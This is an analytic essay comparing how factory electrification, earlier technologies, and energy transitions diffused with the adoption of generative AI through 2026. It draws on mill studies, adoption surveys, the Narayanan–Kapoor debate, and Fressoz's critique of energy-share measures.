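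The estimate for 1920 is firmer than the one for 1900. The average industry used only 0.07 electric horsepower per worker in 1900, against 0.6 in 1920, so a 4 per cent gain in 1900 is large for so few motors. That gain is more believable because the early motors were probably concentrated near water power. Devine found that 85 per cent of manufacturers' own generating capacity in 1899 was hydroelectric. But Fiszbein and colleagues identified nearby power plants mainly from a 1912 map, and when they used a list of plants from 1900 the results became much noisier, though still positive by 1920. Their 10 per cent figure is also a difference between kinds of industry and does not measure the average gain from electrifying a factory.

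The census tables don't describe factory layouts either, so Fiszbein and colleagues could see that a trade hired fewer craftsmen, but not whether shafts still drove its machines. A manufacturer might have made the easy changes by 1900 and put off a new single-storey building until the 1920s, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

Britain got cheap power later than the United States, and David and Wright's comparison of the two countries broadly supports the importance of supply. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its manufacturers used electric power about as widely as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than from 1924 to 1929, but its growth never approached the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more practice in adapting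 to high wages, and that high schools supplied them with workers who could keep learning new routines.

### Inside the mills of North Carolina

Census returns for individual factories in these decades were lost to fire or destroyed by officials, so Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used the yearly reports of North Carolina's labour department, which list each factory. Among the 714 cotton mills he followed from 1905 to 1926, the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent.

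Well-run mills may have been the first to buy electric motors, so a simple comparison could overstate the motors' effect. Damron therefore compared the change in each mill after it electrified with the change over the same years in mills that did not. By this measure, output per worker rose by about 10 per cent and total factor productivity by about 9 per cent. The electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but these explain only a little of the gain. Damron found no sign that they ran more night shifts or made better cloth. By elimination, he attributes most of the improvement to rearranged work, although he, too, could not observe the layout of the machines.

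His comparison of whole and partial electrification supports the same conclusion. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 10 per cent more per worker than mills without it. For mills that combined it with steam or water, the difference was about 1 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. This evidence is weaker than the before-and-after result, because mills that used only electricity may also have been newer or better equipped.

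Popular accounts also say that workers gained control of their time. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* says that steam engines set the pace in the old factories and workers set it in the new ones. This may not have been true in the Carolina mills. Damron notes that textile workers in the 1920s complained of the "stretch-out", in which managers pushed them to tend more machines.

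Some mills waited twenty years to install motors, which is odd if motors brought a gain of 10 per cent. Damron found that access to power was part of the reason. Among factories outside the textile trade, those within 30 kilometres of a working hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, while those between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to do so than more distant ones. Money may also have mattered, since corporations electrified more often than individual owners and partnerships, mostly because they had more capital to invest.

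Existing equipment also delayed the switch to electricity. Mills with water wheels, which cost little to run, were slower to switch than mills that burned coal. New mills adopted electricity sooner than old ones. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did without it. Three of the 19 were in old factories, and five were in towns where no other mill had electric power. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 per cent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills and 41 per cent in those of Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

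### Price, access and reorganisation

Lower energy bills are unlikely to account for most of the gain from electric power. By Devine's figures, energy was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a typical product, so even free power would have saved a typical manufacturer no more than that. Damron's mills gained about three times as much, and the gap that Fiszbein and colleagues measured is of a similar size, although the trades that used the most power must have spent more on energy than the typical factory. Cheap local supply seems to have determined when it made sense for a manufacturer to install motors, while his gains from them depended on what he rearranged afterwards.

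The main disagreement is over how long the rearranging took. Fiszbein and colleagues found changes in the workforce within ten years. David's account of slow redesign fits owners with sound old buildings, and Damron found such owners among the late adopters. An owner building a mill near a power line in 1920 had no reason to wait. I think the national lag came mainly from limited electricity supply before about 1914 and from old plant after that, when utilities were spreading quickly but manufacturers still had shafts and boilers that had not worn out. Growth-accounting studies that Damron cites, which divide growth among its causes, attribute to electrification only a quarter to a half of the rise in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929.

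The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a technology that reaches people over existing networks, as language models do over the internet. If electricity spread slowly because power was expensive and the lines did not reach most factories, such a technology can avoid most of the delay. Firms that adopt it should gain within a few years. The industries that use it most heavily should pull ahead early, as power-intensive industries near dams did, and the national figures should follow as more firms adopt it.

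If reorganisation caused the delay in factories, delivering AI quickly would shorten only the first part of a similar delay. Many firms could have AI while productivity barely moved, much as in 1919, when motors already supplied over half of factory power. The gains would go first to new firms and to those that redesigned their work, and established firms would follow as their old arrangements wore out. David noted in 1990 that this last step is a problem for offices. Filing systems and approval procedures do not physically wear out as boilers and belts do, so nothing forces managers to replace them. Managers can, however, change a procedure without putting up a new building.

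An economist could tell the two explanations apart by comparing old and new firms in the same trade that have had equal access to the technology for several years. If the supply explanation is right, their gains should be similar. If the new firms are well ahead, old habits and equipment are holding the others back, and cheaper access will not help them much.

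## Whether generative AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

American factory owners may not have adopted technology at a typical pace. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag varied widely between technologies and between countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

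Three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization have repeated the exercise with more recent technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, cover 31 technologies in 139 countries and find an average lag of 41 years. They infer when a technology arrived from how its use grew afterwards. Use normally grows very quickly at first and then more slowly, so if telephone use was still climbing steeply in one country in 1950 and had levelled off in its neighbour, the first country probably got its telephones later. The method is rough. Some estimates put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and after discarding these and the statistically imprecise ones, the economists kept only 57 per cent. Their averages include:

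| Technology | Starting year | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The figure for 4G exaggerates the speed-up. Fink and colleagues measure 4G's lag from its commercial launch in Norway but the electric car's from a General Motors prototype, so only the electric car's lag includes the years between invention and commercial launch. Their 4G data also cover everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. And because the records stop in 2023, they could not include a 4G lag of forty years. But the speed-up does not depend on mobile networks. Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag fell by about 0.9 per cent for each later year of invention,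 or about 60 per cent over a century.

A short adoption lag means only that a technology reached a country soon after its invention. Developing countries that have a technology use it, on average, about half as intensively as rich ones do. Companies offered language models in most countries within months of their release, so AI would have one of the shortest lags on record, but we would still not know what people did with it.

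### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can release AI products very quickly. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI methods, applications and adoption each move at a different speed, and that the large economic effects come only with adoption. Narayanan's slides on the essay, presented at a World Bank conference, list obstacles at every stage. Researchers tend to crowd into the same few ideas. A model that passes the bar exam may still be a poor product for lawyers, because their work differs from the exam and they need a tool that is reliable as well as capable. People then have to learn to use the product, and firms have to establish that it is safe. Finally, organisations, laws and norms have to change.

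Narayanan would also measure each stage differently. Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) measure methods, experiments measure how much a product helps its users, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the rest. So a record benchmark score is evidence only about methods, the first stage.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their case and complain that readers became more receptive to their earlier essay after GPT-5 turned out to be disappointing. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expect its effects to come slowly even if it improves quickly, so how good a new model is should not change anyone's mind about their thesis.

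*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues mainly against the idea that AI has spread at record speed because hundreds of millions of people can use each new model at once. "Deployment is not diffusion", it says. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. This is partly because social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify began by invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. A year later ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users, but growth then sped up, and by the time the guide was written it had several times as many.

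They also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day, even though they had access. They add that use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. OpenAI had removed the obstacle for all its users at once by changing its product, which no maker of electric motors could have done for factories.

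Other obstacles are harder to remove. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. Institutions can delay change for decades. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs have become enormous. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made quick, without removing the bottleneck.

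In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made one exception explicit. He said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### What people were doing with AI in 2026

Claims about the speed of adoption often fail to distinguish between four things: having used AI, spending hours with it, redesigning work around it, and producing more as a result. We have good figures on how many people have used AI, rough ones on how many hours they spend with it, and very few on the other two.

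The most detailed American survey is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. About 5,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer it online each quarter for a small payment. They come from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, but the economists weight the answers to match official employment data. Their figure for ChatGPT use was close to one from a survey that chose home addresses at random.

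According to the summary in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the share of adults who used generative AI rose from 45 to 62 per cent between August 2024 and May 2026, and the share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent. Bick and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound because respondents may not notice AI that is built into other software.

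Surveys that ask different questions get different answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of workers surveyed in March 2026 said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Listing tasks helps people remember using AI, and the bureau's definition of AI was broader. In February, Gallup asked 23,717 employees how often they used AI. Tom's Hardware reported that half used it at all, 28 per cent at least a few times a week and 13 per cent daily.

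Businesses report much less use than workers do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses a supplement to the bureau's survey, puts the share at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when larger firms count for more. TechInformed reported on a third survey, of executives, which implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

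These numbers can all be roughly right. An economy might consist of nine shops with 10 employees each and one insurer with 410. If only the insurer uses AI, and half its staff use it, then 10 per cent of firms have adopted AI, 41 per cent of workers use it, and 82 per cent of workers have an employer that has adopted it. A writer can therefore make AI look rare or widespread by choosing the measure. Surveys also differ in whether they ask firms or workers, and an owner may not know that her staff use AI on their phones.

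Changes in survey wording also make adoption rates hard to compare over time. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and then widened the question to cover any business function. Part of the apparent growth between 2025 and 2026 therefore comes from the change in wording. Firms have also overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 per cent, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. By late 2025 their forecasts were close, as just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months and just over 21 per cent did.

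Bick and colleagues found that the average time users spend on AI at work has stayed flat since late 2024, so total use has grown mainly because more people use it. Newcomers probably use AI less than veterans do, so the flat average may hide growth among longer-standing users. Counting non-users as saving nothing, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) puts the time saved by AI at 1.4 per cent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, that is a rise from about 34 to 52 minutes a worker. These figures rest on workers' own guesses at how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. Use seems to be growing faster among scientists. AI assisted 3.9 per cent of their work hours in the spring of 2025 and 10.1 per cent a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*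 (2026), though this series fluctuates from quarter to quarter.

Nobody has a comparable count of how much work has been redesigned, but we can infer something from how workers use AI. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In over 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, so it has spread widely. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and no task had more than 70 per cent. Even among computer programmers, 81 per cent of whom used AI at work, different people used it for different parts of the job. If employers had rebuilt work around AI, we would expect nearly everyone doing the same task to use it. Most employers seem instead to be fitting AI into existing jobs, much as early factory owners put an electric motor where the steam engine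 had been.

Bick and colleagues also estimate how much such use could raise productivity. For each task, they multiply its share of all work by the share of workers doing it who use AI and by the productivity gain for those who use it, then add up the results. If report-writing is 4 per cent of all work, 60 per cent of report-writers use AI, and it makes them 25 per cent more productive, output across the economy rises by 0.6 per cent. If every report-writer used AI, the gain would be 1 per cent.

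If workers had turned all the extra time they reported saving since late 2024 into output, American productivity growth would have been about half a percentage point a year higher, compared with a normal rate of around 2 per cent. Workers surely spent some of that time on breaks or unnecessary tasks instead. Reviewing the evidence to date, Rinehart (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June 2026 that gains on single tasks do not automatically become measurable gains for firms, because those depend heavily on complementary investments.

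The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that he thought the gains had begun to show in national statistics, but that several more periods of growth were needed to confirm a trend (Fortune, 2026). Researchers at Brookings expect lasting effects to take years to appear in the data. I think they are right that the national figures cannot yet settle the matter, because productivity growth can vary by half a point for other reasons.

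### Computers and the internet at the same age

The survey's questions about AI copy those the US government asked about computers and the internet between 1984 and 2003, so Bick, Blandin and Deming could compare the three. They found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer had, and that its total use, at home and at work, had grown faster than that of either earlier technology. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that about 55 per cent of adults used generative AI by August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Only about 20 per cent used a computer three years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, and about 30 per cent used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

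Earlier starting dates would make all three technologies appear to spread more slowly, but the dates matter less than the price. IBM's first personal computer cost more than 1,500 dollars, while ChatGPT was free to anyone with a web browser, and most office workers already had one at work.

People could use generative AI without buying a machine, finding a desk for it or learning to type commands, so it is not surprising that more of them tried it sooner than the personal computer. I find it more surprising that its use at work grew only as fast as the computer's. If the cost of equipment had been the main reason that computers spread slowly through offices, AI should have spread faster there too. This suggests that learning, rules and habit still slow its use at work.

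### Vinsel's case that adoption looks ordinary

The historian Lee Vinsel, who dismisses most early stories about new technologies, argued at a conference of American intellectual historians in November 2026 that generative AI is spreading much as earlier technologies did. He called the adoption of AI so far "totally normal, and boring even" in his remarks, which he published in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology, as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

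Vinsel draws on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, who studied how people adopt new things. He describes adoption as a social process that consists mostly of spreading information and learning. Hype helps by persuading people to experiment. A few enthusiasts show the rest what is possible, and others try it and keep what works for them. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to explain. People stop using things they bought but don't need. Vinsel does not think this will happen with AI, and he told his fellow historians that they already know these tools are useful for historical research.

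The surveys support his view of learning. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and that age, education and sex explained little of the difference between heavy and light users. Workers seem to make a one-off effort to learn AI for something obviously useful, then try it on other tasks. Rules hold other workers back. Only 16.8 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although a prediction based on what the technology can do put the figure at 61 per cent. Bick and colleagues suspect that the handling of sensitive records is one reason.

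But Vinsel describes how people adopt technologies, without saying how quickly. People could adopt generative AI in the ordinary way and still do it much faster than before, if information travels more quickly or the learning is easier. A person can learn to use a chatbot by asking it questions in plain English, which was not possible with earlier machines such as lathes.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept that AI spreads faster because it runs on devices people already own. In the 1990s, they recall, a family heard about the internet, waited for computers to get cheaper, practised at work or at a friend's house, and only then bought a slow connection, which gave them time to prepare. Now everyone can have a new capability on the day of its release and must keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically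 faster. The comparison with the personal computer gives their view some support for use at work. Outside work, where no manager or regulator has to agree, generative AI has spread much faster than the personal computer did.

A more serious objection is that AI might carry out the complementary changes itself. Electric motors could not design the single-storey factories that made them worthwhile, but an AI system can already rewrite a firm's old software, draft its new procedures and train its staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that there is no longer any reason to assume that AI cannot do a given human task, including managing other AIs, since developers can record people doing it and train the next model on the recordings. If that is right, the usual delay could shrink with each new model, because the skill of reorganising work would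 become less scarce.

Brynjolfsson says he has found a small group of "power users" who already hand whole chains of work to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and finish in hours what used to take weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many delays have nothing to do with a shortage of skill. A hospital could get a new procedure from an AI system in an afternoon, but it would still have to decide who is liable if the procedure fails, and it might need a regulator's approval and its doctors' agreement. I expect AI to shorten the delay most in firms where one person can authorise the change, such as small software companies, and the history of electrification is a poor guide to those firms. I expect it to shorten the delay least in hospitals and government offices.

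The sales of AI companies have also grown very fast. Sales are in some ways better evidence than survey answers, because people seldom keep paying for something they have stopped using. If sales grew much faster than the number of users, that would mean some customers were using far more AI than before. A survey that counts users would miss this, because it would give a programmer with twenty agents running overnight the same weight as someone who asks for a recipe once a week. A question about hours spent would also hardly register the agents. But revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain. It also reveals little about how far AI has spread, since a few thousand firms could account for most of it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in September 2026 that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life" (Lambert (2026), in *When will average people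 feel AI’s impact?*), which could be true even while sales grow quickly.

### When a few users are enough

These measurements are relevant to how soon AI changes the ordinary economy, where effects depend on widespread use. But a technology with very few users can still be important by Edgerton's test if each use matters enough, as with the atomic bomb in 1945, when only one state had it.

In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan limited their argument about slow diffusion to jobs and economic growth. They argue that whether criminals or hostile states can do great harm with AI depends instead on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They recall that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines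 in the early years of the internet.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think society can cope without drastic restrictions on AI companies. Automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw for years, and defenders, who had the same tools and fuller access to their own systems, made good use of them. An attack with a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can control. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a powerful model in a few hands must lead to catastrophe, but they don't come from the history of slow diffusion, and slow diffusion makes one part of the problem worse. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. These institutions are slow to buy, learn and approve new defences, while an attacker can start using a new model on the day it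 appears.

Similarly, a laboratory that uses AI for its own research can change how it works without waiting for clients, regulators or the public, and its rivals may not know what it has done. If it made a dangerous discovery or a much better AI system, we could not detect this from the share of American firms using AI that month.

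## Energy transitions and the survival of older fuels

Surveys of AI use cover only a few years, while the record for fuels covers centuries and includes some of the slowest changes historians have documented. In an energy transition, one main energy source replaces another, and analysts usually measure the change by shares of total supply. In the standard account, coal replaced wood and oil then replaced coal, each over many decades. Researchers disagree about how long such changes must take, and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz doubts that most of them happened at all.

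### Where the clock starts and stops

Most studies measure a transition from when a new source has 1 or 10 per cent of a market to when it has 50 or 90 per cent. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet explain in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* how these thresholds are related. A new source's share usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling. On the logistic curve, a symmetrical S-curve, going from 1 to 50 per cent takes about as long as going from 10 to 90 per cent, a period they call the turnover time. A fuel with a turnover time of 40 years needs about 80 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent.

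The choice of dates and places can change the answer several times over. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, gives dates for oil that support at least three answers:

| Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial American well, 1859 | 24% of American energy, 1925 | 66 |
| 2.4% of American energy, 1900 | 24% of American energy, 1925 | 25 |
| First commercial American well, 1859 | 25% of world energy, 1953 | 94 |

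The 25-year figure leaves out four decades when oil was mostly a lamp fuel with a tiny market share, and the 94-year figure covers countries that had few cars until after the Second World War.

How fast a technology appears to spread also depends on whether analysts count new purchases or everything in use. When American regulations brought in catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, every new car had one in less than a year. But drivers kept their old cars, so converters took 10 years to reach 80 per cent of cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98 per cent.

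### Why fuels change slowly

The geographer Vaclav Smil calls energy transitions "prolonged affairs" and expects the largest energy systems to take longest to change. By his figures, which Sovacool reports, coal passed a quarter of the world's energy supply in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England. Oil passed a quarter in 1953. Natural gas had not reached that share by 2016, and nuclear power had reached only 5 per cent. In the United States, coal took 103 years to supply 5 per cent of energy and another 26 to supply 25 per cent, while natural gas took 70 years to go from 1 to 20 per cent.

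Roger Fouquet studied changes in fuels and their uses between 1500 and 1920, and found that the average transition had an innovation phase of more than a century, followed by almost 50 years of spread. His main exception is electric light. Within 25 years it supplied 80 per cent of the artificial light that Americans used, whereas Britain's earlier transitions to town gas and whale oil lighting took between 75 and 126 years. Electric light quickly became cheaper, and it was so much better than a gas flame that people bought far more of it.

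Energy transitions are slow partly because equipment lasts a long time. The owner of a sound boiler has little reason to scrap it, as American mill owners found when electric motors arrived. The need for new infrastructure also causes delay. Grubler and colleagues compared how long several changes in transport took in the United States and the Soviet Union. Replacing steam locomotives on existing track had a turnover time of 12 years in one country and 13 in the other, but building the American railway network took 54 years. For all transport infrastructure together, from canals to airways, the figure was 80 years in both countries. Because a market economy and a planned one changed at such similar speeds, the size and complexity of the job probably mattered more than the economic system.

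Smil notes that people also keep a less efficient engine because they know its faults and can easily get it repaired. Tax rules, safety regulations and training courses develop around a fuel as well. England, the pioneer of coal, gave it up later and more slowly than southern European countries that had adopted it late and used it less.

### Ten fast transitions and a reply

Sovacool had opened a debate on these findings earlier in 2016 with *How long will it take?*, which used recent cases to challenge the view that transitions take decades or centuries. His later paper lists ten such cases. In nine of them, a technology or fuel grew from 1 to 25 per cent of its market in 16 years or less. In the tenth, coal in Ontario fell from 25 per cent of the electricity supply to none.

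| Place | Change | Years | People affected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Efficient office lighting | 7 | 2.3 |
| China | Improved cookstoves | 8 | 592 |
| Indonesia | Bottled-gas stoves | 3 | 216 |
| Brazil | Cars that run on petrol or ethanol | 1 | 2 |
| United States | Air conditioning | 16 | 52.8 |
| Kuwait | Oil | 2 | 0.28 |
| Netherlands | Natural gas | 10 | 11.5 |
| France | Nuclear electricity | 11 | 72.8 |
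| Denmark | Combined heat and power | 3 | 5.1 |
| Ontario | End of coal-fired electricity | 11 | 13 |

Sovacool says these changes affected almost a billion people, but the two stove programmes account for more than four fifths of them. The Indonesian government gave each household a free stove and its first gas cylinder, and cut the kerosene subsidy. The Dutch case involved far more equipment. After prospectors found a huge gas field at Groningen in 1959, gas rose from under 2 per cent of the country's energy to 50 per cent in 1971, and the government decided to close all the coal mines in Limburg, where about 75,000 jobs depended on mining.

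Grubler and colleagues replied that Sovacool had compared unlike things. For Brazil, he counted sales of cars that could run on ethanol. These made up 90 per cent of new car sales by 2009, but only 40 per cent of registered cars a year later, and ethanol supplied only 18 per cent of the energy used on Brazilian roads. Most of his other cases began after engineers elsewhere had spent years making the technology work. This early trial period lasted 22 years on average across 16 energy technologies. In several cases, people only replaced one device with another and needed little new infrastructure. Sovacool's list also leaves out failures, such as the many stove programmes in India that produced no comparable change.

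Grubler and colleagues also objected that Sovacool measured transitions only up to a 25 per cent market share, while the historical studies he cited measured them up to 50. They therefore doubled his durations, leaving out Brazil and Kuwait, and got 6 to 32 years, compared with 47 to 69 for twentieth-century transitions in western Europe. Doubling is too large a correction, because it assumes that a technology gains the same number of percentage points every year. On the logistic curve that they recommend, going from 1 to 50 per cent takes only about a third longer than going from 1 to 25. That would put Sovacool's cases at roughly 4 to 21 years, still well short of the European ones.

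In December, Sovacool and Geels (2016) replied in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions* that different parts of an energy system change at different speeds and that analysts should say which part and which scale they mean. They also wanted more research on diffusion that speeds up because costs fall or the technology improves. Their reply leaves Grubler's main claim standing, since Indonesia can change its stoves quickly while the world's energy supply changes slowly.

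France is the hardest of the ten cases to explain away, because it built heavy infrastructure in a large country. In response to the oil crisis of the 1970s, its government began a programme that built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989, and nuclear power rose from 4 per cent of the country's electricity in 1970 to almost 40 per cent in 1982. But France already had a grid, one state-owned utility ordered the reactors to standard designs, and electricity was only part of the country's energy use. A country can evidently change a large system within about fifteen years when a few people can make all the main decisions, but nobody has that authority over the world's energy supply.

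### Fuels that add up

Both sides in this exchange measured success mostly by each fuel's share of the total. Fressoz, in *More and More and More*, argues that shares are misleading because the world has kept using more of nearly every fuel. People now cut about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year for fuel, three times as much as a century ago. In 2019 wood still supplied twice as much energy as nuclear power. Miners have dug 95 per cent of history's coal since 1900, well after the period that historians usually call the age of coal.

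Edgerton had already shown how long old technologies survive, but Fressoz goes further and argues that new fuels increased the demand for old ones. Coal mines needed wooden props to hold up their tunnel roofs. He told CNRS News (*The myth of energy transition*, 2025) that British mines used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of props a year in the early twentieth century, compared with the 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood the British had burned a century earlier. Timber for props also needs about four times as much land as firewood, because the trees have to grow for longer, so Britain needed more forest after its switch to coal than before. Similarly, oil mostly powers vehicles, which are made of steel, and steelmakers burn coal. Even Sovacool's Danish case fits Fressoz's account better than the usual one, in which new fuels replace old ones, since Danish power stations went from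 90 per cent oil to 95 per cent coal between 1976 and 1981.

Fressoz blames the emphasis on shares on forecasters who wanted to promote nuclear power. According to *The Accumulation of Energies* (Bickhardt 2025), the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti made the decisive change at a research institute near Vienna in the 1970s. Earlier charts had stacked the fuels, so readers could see the total grow. Marchetti plotted each fuel's share instead, which made the fuels seem to replace one another. Grubler worked at the same institute, and the S-curves he and his colleagues use come from this tradition, though that does not make them wrong.

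A defender of the share measure can answer that it was meant for a different question. Suppose a country gets 100 units of energy a year from wood and none from coal, and a century later gets 100 from wood and 900 from coal. Wood's share has fallen from 100 to 10 per cent, although people burn as much of it as before. Shares are the right measure for finding out what powered the country's factories, but amounts are better for judging the effect on its forests. Fressoz partly concedes this, telling CNRS News that in the industrial countries of 1900 wood had become a negligible source of energy beside coal. But amounts matter more for his subject, because the climate responds to the tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit.

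Fressoz's claim that fuels increase the demand for one another holds better in some cases than in others. In *The Myth of Clean Energy*, a review of his work, the economic historian Jackson (2025) expects some readers to dispute how Fressoz counts the inputs to each fuel, and figures in the review partly support them. Surface mines use 1 to 2.5 litres of diesel for each tonne of coal, and that diesel contains less than half of one per cent of the energy in the coal. Coal mining therefore depends on oil without adding much to the demand for it. Pit props are a better example of Fressoz's claim, because mines used large amounts of wood for them.

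Fressoz also accepts that diesel replaced steam engines, that whale oil disappeared as a fuel, and that electricity generation is now undergoing a transition. He says in his preface that the lack of past transitions does not make a future one impossible. Some French critics have still called him a defeatist. Bickhardt rejects the charge but complains that the book never describes the alternative Fressoz has in mind.

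Fressoz gives strong evidence that people keep using old technologies, sometimes in growing quantities. But this is little reason to expect a new technology to have small effects, because coal transformed Britain while the British were using more wood than ever. People could likewise keep writing by hand, hiring accountants and running forty-year-old payroll programs in a world that AI had changed completely.

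### Electricity for AI

Energy history is a poor guide to how quickly software spreads. Catalytic converters remained rare for years because old cars stayed in use, and software has no equivalent delay. AI services that run over the internet are more like diesel locomotives, which ran on existing track, than like a new railway. Grubler and colleagues cite two classic studies of industrial inventions, in which turnover times ranged from 2 years for the beer can in American breweries to 52 years for a device in British textile mills. Initial cost, expected profit and the industry explained most of the difference. A chatbot's low initial cost should put it towards the faster end of that range.

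The data centres that run AI are much more like the energy systems that Smil describes, because they are large and expensive and need power lines and a supply of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) describes this as a possible doubling that would strain electricity grids. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15 per cent a year, slightly less than the 17 per cent that the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives for 2025. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent that year.

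Data centres would still use a modest share of the world's electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports the IEA's forecast that total demand will rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030. Data centres' share would grow from a little under 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, and they would account for roughly a tenth of the increase. Other uses add as much demand every few months as data centres would add over the whole period, so a global shortage of power is unlikely to stop AI before 2030.

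The harder problem is getting power to a particular site. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* puts the projects waiting for a grid connection at more than 2,500 gigawatts worldwide. This total includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it does not measure AI's unmet demand. New equipment and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect fairly soon. But a developer with the money, chips and building may still have to wait for a local utility to reinforce its lines.

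Some developers, mostly in the United States, are trying to avoid the queue by generating their own power from natural gas. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, satellite images show that many of these projects are still at an early stage. Generating power on site is difficult partly because an AI data centre's demand rises and falls quickly and by large amounts. Data-centre operators have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors. These agreements covered 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 45 gigawatts in 2026. Grubler and colleagues found that nuclear power and jet aircraft got through their early trials unusually quickly around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price. AI companies may now do something similar for small reactors, though the agreements will supply no electricity until the reactors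 are built.

Fressoz's distinction between shares and amounts applies to data centres. The IEA expects their electricity use to double while their carbon dioxide emissions rise by 70 per cent. Each unit of electricity would cause about 15 per cent less carbon dioxide than now, but a new technology would again be increasing the use of old fuels, as coal mines did with wood.

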